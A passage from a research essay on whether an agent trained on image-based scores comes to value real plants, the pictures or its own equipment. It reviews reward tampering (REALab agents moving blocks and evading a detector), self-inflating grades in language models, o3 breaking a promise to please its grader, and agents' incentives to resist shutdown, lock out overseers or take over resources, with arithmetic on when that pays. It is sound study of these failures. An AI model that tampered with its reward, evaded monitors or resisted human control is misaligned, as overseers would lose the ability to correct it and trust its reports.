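1. selection favoured producing $R$ in response to $C$, and
2. if selection also favoured producing $R$ in response to $Q$, it did so because this was a means of responding to $C$, and not the other way round.

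On Neander's account, a frog's visual state is about the speck in front of it because the frog responds to the retinal pattern in order to respond to the speck, and never the reverse. Peter Schulte objects with an imaginary case in which toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at insects that turn red when they eat it. The toads respond to the redness as a means of responding to the potassium, so Neander's conditions make their visual state about potassium, although Neander wanted such states to be about visible features. By the same reasoning, if green leaves were a reliable sign of nitrogen, a gardener's perception of green might in some circumstances be about nitrogen.

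The second condition gives different results for the garden agent depending on whose selection counts. The training program strengthened whatever raised the picture-based score, so responding to plants helped only by producing green pictures. This is the reverse of the frog's situation and suggests that the state is about pictures. But the designers may have tried twenty networks and kept the one that grew the best tomatoes. On Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics, design can give a state its function, just as learning can, and the designers selected for plants. If a gardener checked the leaves and corrected the scores, the two kinds of selection would agree more closely.

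Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this kind of theory to trained models. They think some language models, particularly those trained on human feedback, have internal states that refer to the world because those states have the right causal and historical relations to it. They also think training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to the world.

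### Having a concept of the garden and wanting something for it

David Papineau extends teleosemantics to desires. On his theory, a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing. If learning did the selecting, that effect is whatever conditions were rewarding, so the garden agent's desire would seem to be for green pictures. But a desire has a chain of effects. Wanting food leads to eating, then to nutrients in the blood, then to survival, and critics doubt that Papineau can pick out one of them as what the desire is for. The agent's chain runs from an open valve to wet soil, green leaves, a green picture and a high score.

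A desire's history can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Paul Pietroski describes the kimu, colour-blind creatures among which a mutation produces an internal state that red things trigger. Kimu with the mutation enjoy being in this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for that reason, so on Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards it. Millikan accepts her theory's verdict and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Even so, knowing that the kimu go towards red is more useful for predicting what they will do.

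The two agents with identical picture streams raise the same difficulty. They could finish training as exactly the same network, even though one has a concept that refers to plants and the other has a concept that refers to bits. They would then do the same things given the same inputs, so if one would play a recording and let its tomatoes die, the other would too. What their concepts refer to depends partly on what produced the pictures during training, but that difference can't affect their behavior if it didn't change the network.

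Even if philosophers agreed that the first agent's concept refers to real tomatoes, the agent might not care about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that states that refer to the world are enough for agency, and Taylor said that a system can know about human values without caring about them. Similarly, the garden agent could have a concept that refers to the tomato plants, use it to work out that they will die by Thursday without water, and water them only because dead plants would turn the picture brown.

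## Why an agent might build its own screens and guard them

Suppose the garden agent's goal has become attached to the picture or to the machinery, and the agent doesn't care about tomatoes for their own sake. It wants green pictures to keep coming, so it has some reason to sustain, build and guard its equipment. The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead the agent looks, what it can do, and what else it wants.

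### Keeping the feed running

If the agent gets a point for every year of green pictures and none after its screen breaks, it has a reason to guard the screen, because it would miss all the later points if the screen failed. Even this simple reason depends on green pictures scoring above zero, the score for a broken screen.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) count an agent as dead when it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected total reward, death is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of zero. An agent that knows how its environment works will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and it can still get a positive one, and will seek death if its rewards are always negative.

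An agent that scores each green year as 1 and each brown year as 0 would collect 95 points over a century with 95 green years and 5 brown ones. If its designers subtract 1 from every year's score, the same century is worth −5. Shutting itself down today is worth 0 in both cases, so the agent with the lower scores would shut itself down. Subtracting the same amount from every score normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but it does here because the subtraction doesn't apply to shutting down.

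The agent must also believe that it could lose the feed. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, which has to learn how its environment works, grows ever more confident that it will survive, whatever the true danger, because all its evidence comes from times when it did survive. It may still expect that an action it has never taken would kill it. A garden agent that learned this way might refuse to touch the power cable but do nothing about a cable that was slowly wearing out. To plan for that, it would need to know how cables in general behave.

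### What a more reliable screen is worth

If a screen has a 1% chance of failing permanently in any year, it lasts 100 years on average. If guarding it (with better cooling or a lock on the door, for example) cuts that chance to 0.01%, the average rises to 10,000 years. An agent that values every year equally then gains 9,900 years of pictures on average.

Many formal agents give later rewards less weight. If each year counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the year before, and $p$ is the yearly chance of failure, the expected total is

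$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left[\gamma(1-p)\right]^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

| Yearly chance of failure | Every year counts equally | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 91 | 16.8 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 909 | 20.0 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 999 | 20.0 |

With $\gamma = 0.95$, making the screen a hundred times more reliable adds only about three years' worth of pictures. Doing it again adds about two weeks' worth, because even a screen that never failed would be worth only 20 years of pictures. This agent would make a modest effort to protect its screen but not an extreme one, while the agent in the second column would give up almost anything for either improvement. The case for guarding therefore depends on how the agent values the future, which isn't determined by its wanting green pictures.

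The designers may not know how far ahead their agent will plan. They can choose a discount factor for training, but the agent could learn a goal with a different time horizon. For example, an agent trained only on episodes that run from planting to harvest has never had to weigh a gain ten years away.

### People, spares and power

Suppose half of the 1% yearly risk comes from people who might switch the agent off, and the agent could try to lock them out. If it succeeds, the yearly risk falls to 0.5%. If they catch it trying, they switch it off at once. For the agent with $\gamma = 0.95$, success raises the total from 16.8 to 18.3, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 8%. For an agent that counts every year equally, success raises the total from 100 to 200, so the attempt is worthwhile at any chance below 50%.

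A long horizon isn't enough to make an agent guard its screen. An agent that can only open a valve, move a shade and switch on a lamp can't lock anyone out, however much it would gain. It also depends on the gardener, who might pull the plug but also mends the cable. If she prevents more failures than she is likely to cause, locking her out shortens the screen's life, so the agent has no reason to do it until it can make the repairs itself.

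It must also have no other desire that weighs against the plan. Training could have left it with a dislike of disobeying people or a slight concern for the gardener. The agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ gains about a year and a half of pictures by locking her out, so a fairly modest concern would be enough to stop it. An agent that counts all years equally gains a century of pictures, and would gain far more if she were the last remaining danger.

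Spare screens take fewer resources than guarding. If two screens fail independently, and the agent replaces a broken one before the other can fail, the chance of losing both in the same year is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, or 0.01%. A second screen protects as well as all the guarding in the second row of the table, and a third lowers the chance to the figure in the last row.

Any fixed number of screens will eventually all fail at the same time. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proves that the number of copies need grow only with the logarithm of time to give a chance of lasting forever. The garden agent could keep one screen for each digit in the year number: one through year 9, two through year 99, and seven in year one million. It would then have about a 90% chance of never losing them all. Most of the risk falls in the first nine years, when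 it has only one screen.

This arithmetic holds only if the failures are independent, which Sandberg and Armstrong admit is very hard to arrange. If all the screens share a power supply with a 0.1% yearly chance of failing for good, one screen lasts 91 years on average, two last 909, and no number of screens can average more than 1,000. After the second screen, the agent gains far more from a second power supply than from a third screen. Each time the agent removes one shared risk, however, another becomes the largest. For example, the two supplies may burn the same fuel, use parts from the same factory and stand on land that belongs to the same people.

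An agent with a long enough horizon could trace these risks to causes far from the screen. Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to last indefinitely, "being many or being smart". This agent would need both, because extra copies would not protect against something that destroys all of them.

Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that large reductions in long-term risk need not take enormous resources. This seems to conflict with The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which describes an agent using all the energy on Earth for what it calls a fortress around its camera. Both can be right, because removing most of the risk takes few resources, and only an agent that gives great weight to the small remaining risk would use far more to reduce it.

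### Faking the picture

An agent whose goal is to see images of a garden doesn't need a real garden. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared four types of idealised agent, patterned on AIXI, that can rewrite their own inputs. They call any mechanism for doing this a delusion box. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box. The box changes nothing at first, but the agent can reprogram it with each action.

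The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1. It may first have to become confident that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it will use the box at the latest when

$$P(\text{box exists}) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that already gardens well has less to gain from cheating and more to lose if the attempt fails. One that earns 0.95 might wait until it is 95% sure that cheating will work, while one that earns 0.5 would need to be at most 67% sure.

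The goal-seeking agent wants to receive a series of observations that counts as success as soon as possible, so it programs the box to produce the shortest such series. The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box send a monotonous signal. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

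Ring and Orseau notice that, of the three agents that cheat, only the reinforcement-learning agent can still see what is going on around it, because it can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observation alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them. A garden agent with a picture goal is in the same position, because the picture is all it observes. While it feeds itself last summer's recording, it can't see the gardener coming to unplug it.

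In the second half of the paper, the agent's code is part of the world, and the world can change it. Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. It would normally avoid the delusion box, since it needs accurate information about anything that might alter the code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaves like the survival agent. The box gives the reinforcement-learning agent full reward for as long as its code is intact, and a change of code would turn it into a "simpleton" that gets nothing. To maximise its reward, it therefore has to keep its code intact, as the survival agent does.

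The two agents still have different goals. The survival agent would protect its code even if there were no reward, while the reinforcement-learning agent protects it as a means to reward. The garden agent's two possible goals differ in a similar way. With a machinery goal, it would value the working screen itself, but with a picture goal, it would give up the screen if a technician connected its input to something more reliable.

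An agent that fakes its input still needs equipment. Ring and Orseau's box never breaks down or runs out of electricity, but a real recording is stored on a disk and needs a computer to play it. If the agent plays the recording on the screen, it no longer needs the garden or the camera, and if it sends the recording straight to its input, it doesn't need the screen either. An agent with a picture goal might therefore end up guarding a disk, a processor and a cable, with no screens. Once an agent can bypass screens, only a machinery goal gives it a reason to build them.

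An agent can cheat in this way without guarding anything. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports that language models inflated the grades they gave themselves when those grades determined their reward. An agent has a reason to guard a fake only if it cares how long the fake will last.

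*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) predicts that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, because doing so, like taking drugs, would lead to death and little long-term reward. It also refers readers to Ring and Orseau, who expect the opposite. The two predictions are compatible if the agent makes itself safe first. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before it uses the box, and that it could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Until then, a garden agent with a picture goal and a long horizon would do well to keep watering, because the gardener would unplug it if the tomatoes died, and its designers would see a healthy garden.

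### Goals that expand and goals that stop

If the agent only wants to see one picture forever, more resources can only make this more reliable. If it heavily discounts the future, it might settle for a few spares and a generator, and do little after that. If it counts every year equally, it will keep looking for anything that could disable all its equipment at once, including people. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which an agent takes over the world and neutralises every intelligent threat so that it can give itself maximal reward from then on. Such an agent expands to become more secure, and gains less and less as it does so.

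An agent that wants as many screens as possible always has a use for more material, and discounting may not restrain it. If it can increase its screens by 10% a year, each year is worth $1.1 \times 0.95 = 1.045$ times the one before, even with a yearly discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$. The screens it has in year 100 are then worth about 82 times as much to it as the ones it has now, so it would put almost everything into growth until it ran short of materials. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a similar example of a machine that wants to play chess as well as possible and dismantles infrastructure and human bodies to enlarge its circuits.

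A machinery goal could easily lead an agent to want many screens, since nothing in the idea of a working screen limits how many there should be. A picture goal is less likely to do this. The garden agent, for example, has one input, and one recording can fill it. A second screen would be useful only as a spare, unless the agent also wanted more inputs or more copies of itself looking at pictures.

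The agent might have a goal it can finish, such as one good harvest on the screen and nothing afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even an agent with such a goal may not stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, summarises his example of an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips and always finds it slightly more valuable to check its count than to do nothing. The AI turns most available resources into infrastructure at people's expense, a result Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

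The paperclip example applies less well to an agent that wants to receive a certain picture. The AI in the example could be wrong about whether its paperclips exist or are well made, but this agent can see the picture it receives. It could still doubt its memory or its clock, though it has much less to check. An agent that wants a screen to have displayed something is closer to the paperclip case, because its input might have been faked.

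One could also build the agent to be content with 99% certainty. Yudkowsky objects, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that a threshold sets only a minimum. Filling a warehouse with screens also reaches 99%, and a lazy agent might find that the easiest way to do its job is to build another agent that isn't lazy. His objection shows that the threshold doesn't rule out expansion, but it gives no reason to expect expansion when switching on one working screen is the easiest option, as it nearly always would be for the garden agent.

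If the agent cares only about the current episode, which lasts a year, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.01% is worth at most 1% of the year's pictures, or less than four days' worth. It has no use for a factory that would take two years to build. The guide to Bostrom's book lists short time horizons and goals that need few resources among the reasons long-term investment in infrastructure should be less attractive.

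The episode has to end on a fixed date, though. If it lasts until somebody presses a reset button, and the agent collects points until then, guarding the button is worth as much as guarding the screen. With a fixed date, an agent could still do harm within the year, for example by taking a hospital's generator during a power cut, but it would have no reason to prepare for the following year.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects, in a passage the same guide quotes, that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that wanting to dominate others is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. The derivation here doesn't assume any wish to dominate, but it does assume a goal that more control would serve. Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something still applies to that assumption, since a very intelligent agent with a one-year picture goal could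 leave almost everything alone.

### Would it leave everyone else alone?

An agent that cares only about pictures could still come into conflict with people. In a forum question, *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, someone suggests that advanced AIs would most often "brick" themselves by working out how to give themselves reward and then losing interest in everything else. *What is wireheading?* answers a similar worry by noting that such an AI could still be a problem if it acted to make sure nobody stopped it. The disagreement is again about the horizon, specifically whether the AI treats the reward it has as something it could lose.

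Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the objection in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer to *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* begins with the claim that no digital realm exists apart from physical infrastructure. Even a recording that plays forever is a physical process in a machine. Their example of mining suggests that the things people value for their own sake are only a small part of the world they use. The garden agent would value only one picture for its own sake, but it might use copper, fuel and land to produce it.

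Yudkowsky argues against expecting an advanced AI to leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is large enough for it to take what it wants elsewhere. The Earth blocks about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and an AI collecting all of that light would lose this share by leaving a gap for the Earth. The loss is tiny, but an agent with no concern for anyone on Earth has no reason to accept it. He compares this to expecting a man with $170 billion to hand over $77 because he can afford it. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point about the energy in living things, which an AI could harvest in addition to sunlight.

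These replies are convincing for an agent that wants as many screens as possible. They barely apply to one that needs only a single processor and a small generator, because it has no use for the rest of the sunlight. It could still see people as a threat. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Even an agent with modest needs would therefore have a motive to act against people, provided it has a long horizon and expects to win.

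People would probably treat the quiet agent as faulty. Yudkowsky remarks that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build a new one. The owners of a garden agent that sat watching last summer's tomatoes would do the same, and they would want their computer back. An agent whose goal ended with the season might not resist, but one that wanted the picture forever would have had a reason to prepare to resist while the tomatoes were still alive.

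## What trained systems have done with their sensors and scores

Nobody seems to have tested the argument about screens directly. A test would need an agent that had learned from images alone, a screen it could reach and protect, and a way to tell whether the agent valued the screen itself or only the pictures it showed. The closest published designs involve agents that fake what they sense, but the agents don't build or guard a screen.

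*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid world in which an agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees to fool the program that computes its reward. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran a similar experiment with a simplified relative of AIXI. The agent searched a grid for a tile that dispenses reward, planning six steps ahead. Another tile would make everything the agent perceived maximally rewarding. As soon as that tile came within six steps, the agent gave up the search, went straight there, and did nothing useful afterwards. This is a small version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. But Aslanides built the agent to maximise predicted reward, so the result is not evidence about which goals training produces.

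### A television in a maze

The best-known case of an agent held up by a screen dates from 2018. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for being surprised. A network predicts a compressed description $\phi(x_{t+1})$ of the next picture, and the agent's reward is higher the less probable the network thought the actual one was:

$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

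In one test, agents navigated a nine-room maze from pixels and received a single point for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that point alone never found the room. When the curiosity reward was added, they typically learned to reach it every time, because unfamiliar rooms are surprising and the reward for surprise led them to keep exploring.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Suppose the television has 30 equally likely channels (an invented number). Even a perfect predictor then has a surprise of $\log 30 \approx 3.4$ at every press, while the surprise from a corridor fades once the network has learned what corridors look like. As expected, the television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still came to reach the goal consistently with enough training. *Episodic Curiosity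 through Reachability* (2018) describes the agent as switching channels forever instead of moving, a more dramatic result than Burda and colleagues reported.

The television was part of the scene, like the tomatoes, and had no role in producing the agents' images. The agents sought unpredictability, so a pair of dice might have attracted them just as well. A garden agent with a picture goal instead wants the picture to stay green. Nothing threatened the television, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would defend it.

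Later work changed the definition of curiosity and largely removed the effect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) had the agent estimate how much of its prediction error was noise it could never learn to predict. In a six-room grid world, a noisy television greatly reduced the number of places an ordinary curious agent visited but hardly affected the new agent. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), the distraction was a set of blocks that changed colour at random. Agents curious about hidden states, the latent variables in their world models, resisted it better than agents curious about prediction errors. Aslanides had already found a similar split among hand-built planners. Those that sought unpredictable observations fixated on noise, while one that sought to improve its beliefs explored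 normally, much as Ring and Orseau had expected of their knowledge-seeking agent.

A reward that depends on latent variables can therefore make a flickering screen less attractive. In these experiments, though, the designers wrote that dependence into the reward themselves. The garden agent's designers have only a score computed from pictures, and they don't know which variables the agent's goal depends on.

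### A coin that moved

In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. (The game with the star at the edge of the screen, which came up in Cohen's interview, is probably a version of this.)

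*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent made no detour for the coin, and the difference could be due to its being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

A little variety in training greatly reduces this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found far less of it when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

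Even so, these networks revise their goals less readily than an ideal reader of the training record would. In the garden calculation, a single frozen screen was enough to refute the garden hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the corner was no longer a perfect guide, but agents kept using it until the region was quite large. A few frozen nights might therefore do little to change a trained agent's garden goal, and a few corrections from the gardener might do little to change a picture goal.

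In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned to follow colour rather than shape. A garden agent with the same bias might accept a green tarpaulin in place of plants.

These results support the second step of the argument, that training may not settle what a goal is about. But the rival goals in these tests were a coin and a place, or a colour and a shape. None of the tests offered the agent a choice between a coin and a picture of a coin, so they give no evidence about which link in the chain that produces an image a goal will attach to.

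### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where an agent can change its recorded reward, unlike an ordinary video game, where the agent can't reach the program that computes it. The agent walks around collecting apples, and its reward is recorded as the distance between two blocks in the same world. Normally, the simulator moves one block to record the correct reward. But the agent can pick up and move either block, and its learning algorithm will then read the wrong number.

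*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) gives results for several kinds of agent in a task where they collect apples. The best strategy is to gather the small apples, worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large one worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the number read from the blocks differed from the correct number by more than 10 at any point. The return counts only real apples.

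| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector noticed tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of its own latest action, in two versions | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action, in two versions | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |

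The agent in the second row walked straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agent in the third row learned to evade the detector by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The agents in the fourth row optimised only the immediate effect of each action. They collected apples until their route took them next to a block, and then picked up the block. Like the garden agent with a one-year goal, they had no reason to make preparations that would help only later. The agents in the last row received approval for an action other than the one they had just taken, so moving a block couldn't improve the grade for moving it.

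Agents that could control their reward signal did so and performed much worse at the task. This doesn't show that they had a goal about the signal. Training continued throughout, and carrying a block away produced an enormous reading, so the algorithm would have strengthened whatever computation led to picking blocks up. Turner's trash robot would acquire a habit of pressing its own button in the same way. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the equipment working. Even the agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

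The agents also weren't looking after the blocks. In a sense they used the blocks up, by making them useless for recording apples, and nothing in the world would break or remove them. Kumar and colleagues mention visual displays as an interesting alternative to blocks. A version with a display that could fail and that the agent could repair would come close to the missing experiment.

### Robots scored by camera

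Some robots now learn from scores based on pictures, as the garden agent does. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* cites an early example from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. This is much like shining a lamp on brown leaves to make them look green.

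*CriticHack* (2026) shows that the problem persists in current robotics. Developers increasingly tune robots with reward models, which are networks that score a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. In one experiment, a robot in a simulator had to open a particular drawer. Training it against a reward model called Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training the same robot on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised only the success rate. The effect of training against Robometer also appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

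Robometer scored opening the correct drawer above opening the wrong one. But most of the robot's early failures made hardly any progress and scored very low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored much better. Training therefore moved the robot away from the low-scoring failures and towards opening both the correct drawer and the wrong one. A garden agent's scoring program could fail in the same way even if it always scored healthy leaves highest, as long as it scored painted leaves well above dead ones and the agent often started out with dead ones.

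The success rate rose in this experiment, which would have pleased designers who watched only that figure. But the robot opened the wrong drawer without interfering with the camera, and it may have had no representation of the camera or the score.

### Models that grade themselves

A language model can interfere with its score more simply if it is allowed to write the score itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The model answered, then graded its answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, this grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

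When the Llama model graded its own summaries for reward, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined its reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so using them as the reward added roughly 0.37 to the gap. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, which compares wording with a reference summary and so can give a low mark to a good summary that is worded differently.

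Grade inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is much clearer. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which suggests that a model can cheat on the score and still do the task.

Africa and Ting also prove that cheating is the best policy under certain assumptions. If some action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work never earns more than $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, then cheating now is better by at least

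$$1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

The result holds for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. A garden agent guards its screen only if it cares about the distant future, but it gains immediately from faking its picture. If honest gardening earns 0.95, faking immediately earns at least 0.05 more.

The proof is about what maximises reward, but the model in the experiment doesn't need to reason about that. If it starts to write "1" more often, it gets more reward, and training makes "1" more likely still. The result could be no more than a habit of giving top marks.

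### The task or the grader

To find out whether a model is pursuing the score, researchers can change what it believes about the score and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with models from OpenAI. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers in training) prefers double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is how often a copy uses double quotes, the measure is

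$$R(\text{grader: double, leadership: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, leadership: double})$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's taste over the users'. The documents have to describe a conflict between the two, because if they described only the grader's taste, a model whose goal was to please users might adopt it too, on the assumption that users shared it.

To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tests.

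They then applied it to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. Its choices in conflicts between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

In a more serious test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then has to choose between keeping its promise and finishing its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. A model loyal to the leadership would have broken the promise more often in the second case. For an early version,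 the figures were 40% and 24%.

The equivalent test for the garden agent would be to convince one copy that the scoring program gives high scores to yellow leaves while the designers prefer green ones, and to convince another copy of the opposite. The test with the promise is better evidence of a goal about the score than the results with the blocks or the self-grades, because the researchers never rewarded the model for breaking the promise in this test. They changed only its beliefs, and it acted on what it believed about the grader.

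This evidence is still limited. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, such as to avoid having its goals changed. They also expect the tendency to vary with the situation, and they measured it mostly in coding. Training models to cheat on tests strengthened the tendency by very different amounts. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

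According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model's world model therefore seems to include a latent variable for a grader that it never observes directly.

OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

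### Exploiting a channel, wanting it and caring for its hardware

Researchers have repeatedly seen trained systems exploit the channel that carries their score. Examples include the agents that carried off the blocks, the gripper in front of the camera, and the models that gave themselves top marks. A habit that training happened to reward is enough to explain each case.

Showing that an agent has a goal about the channel requires seeing it pursue the signal in a new way when the old way stops working. The late version of o3 comes closest, since it changed its behaviour to suit a grader it had only read about. There is no comparable evidence for agents trained on images. One could look for it by training an agent in REALab, then storing the reward in a new object, such as a dial, and letting the agent see how the dial works. An agent that only had a habit of grabbing blocks would presumably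 keep grabbing them.

Care for the hardware behind the signal would be different again, because the agent would have to give something up to keep a screen or a computer working. This behavior would count as a substrate goal, rather than a way to keep the pictures coming, only if it continued after someone connected the agent's input to another source. None of these experiments showed either kind of care, and they could hardly have, because none put the hardware at risk.

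One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments does show how such a goal might arise. Their agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them wasted time. The agents had come to pursue keys, which had once been only a means of opening chests.

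A screen could become like a key for an agent that had to keep finding or mending screens during training. The garden agent's screen has always been there, and training never rewarded the agent for looking after it. The agent could have developed a substrate goal this way only if its designers had made screen repair part of the job.

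## Ways to attach a goal to the world behind the images

The designers of the garden agent want it to care about plants, but a program can take only pictures, scores and the variables of a world model as input. Researchers have proposed several ways to attach a goal to the outside world using only these inputs, and most of them leave part of the work to the designers.

### A goal about inferred states

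Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a world model from everything it has seen and done, and then evaluates the hidden states that the model infers:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history of observations and actions, $q$ is its world model, and $z$ is one possible course of hidden states. For the garden agent, $u_q$ could be 1 if the plants are healthy in $z$ and 0 if they aren't. Then $u(h)$ is the probability that the plants are healthy, given the agent's history.

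Suppose that in a week the agent will assign a probability of 0.9 to the plants being healthy if it waters them and keeps watching. If it plays a recording and stops watering, the images will still show healthy plants. But its history will include the decision to play the recording, and its model predicts that plants die without water, so the probability will fall to 0.1. The agent therefore keeps watering. It also sees no value in playing the recording once the plants are dead. This works only because the history includes the agent's actions. If the agent inferred the state of the plants from observations alone, a week of green images would be good evidence that they were healthy.

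Hibbard proves the point for a small example. Three switches run through a cycle of seven patterns, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them ends up in the wrong position. The agent sees two of the switches and gets a point whenever it correctly names the position of the third. It can also overwrite both of its readings, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but it leaves them alone because it would otherwise lose track of the cycle and guess less well. This result depends on the 1% errors, because if the switches were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned the cycle would lose nothing by blinding itself.

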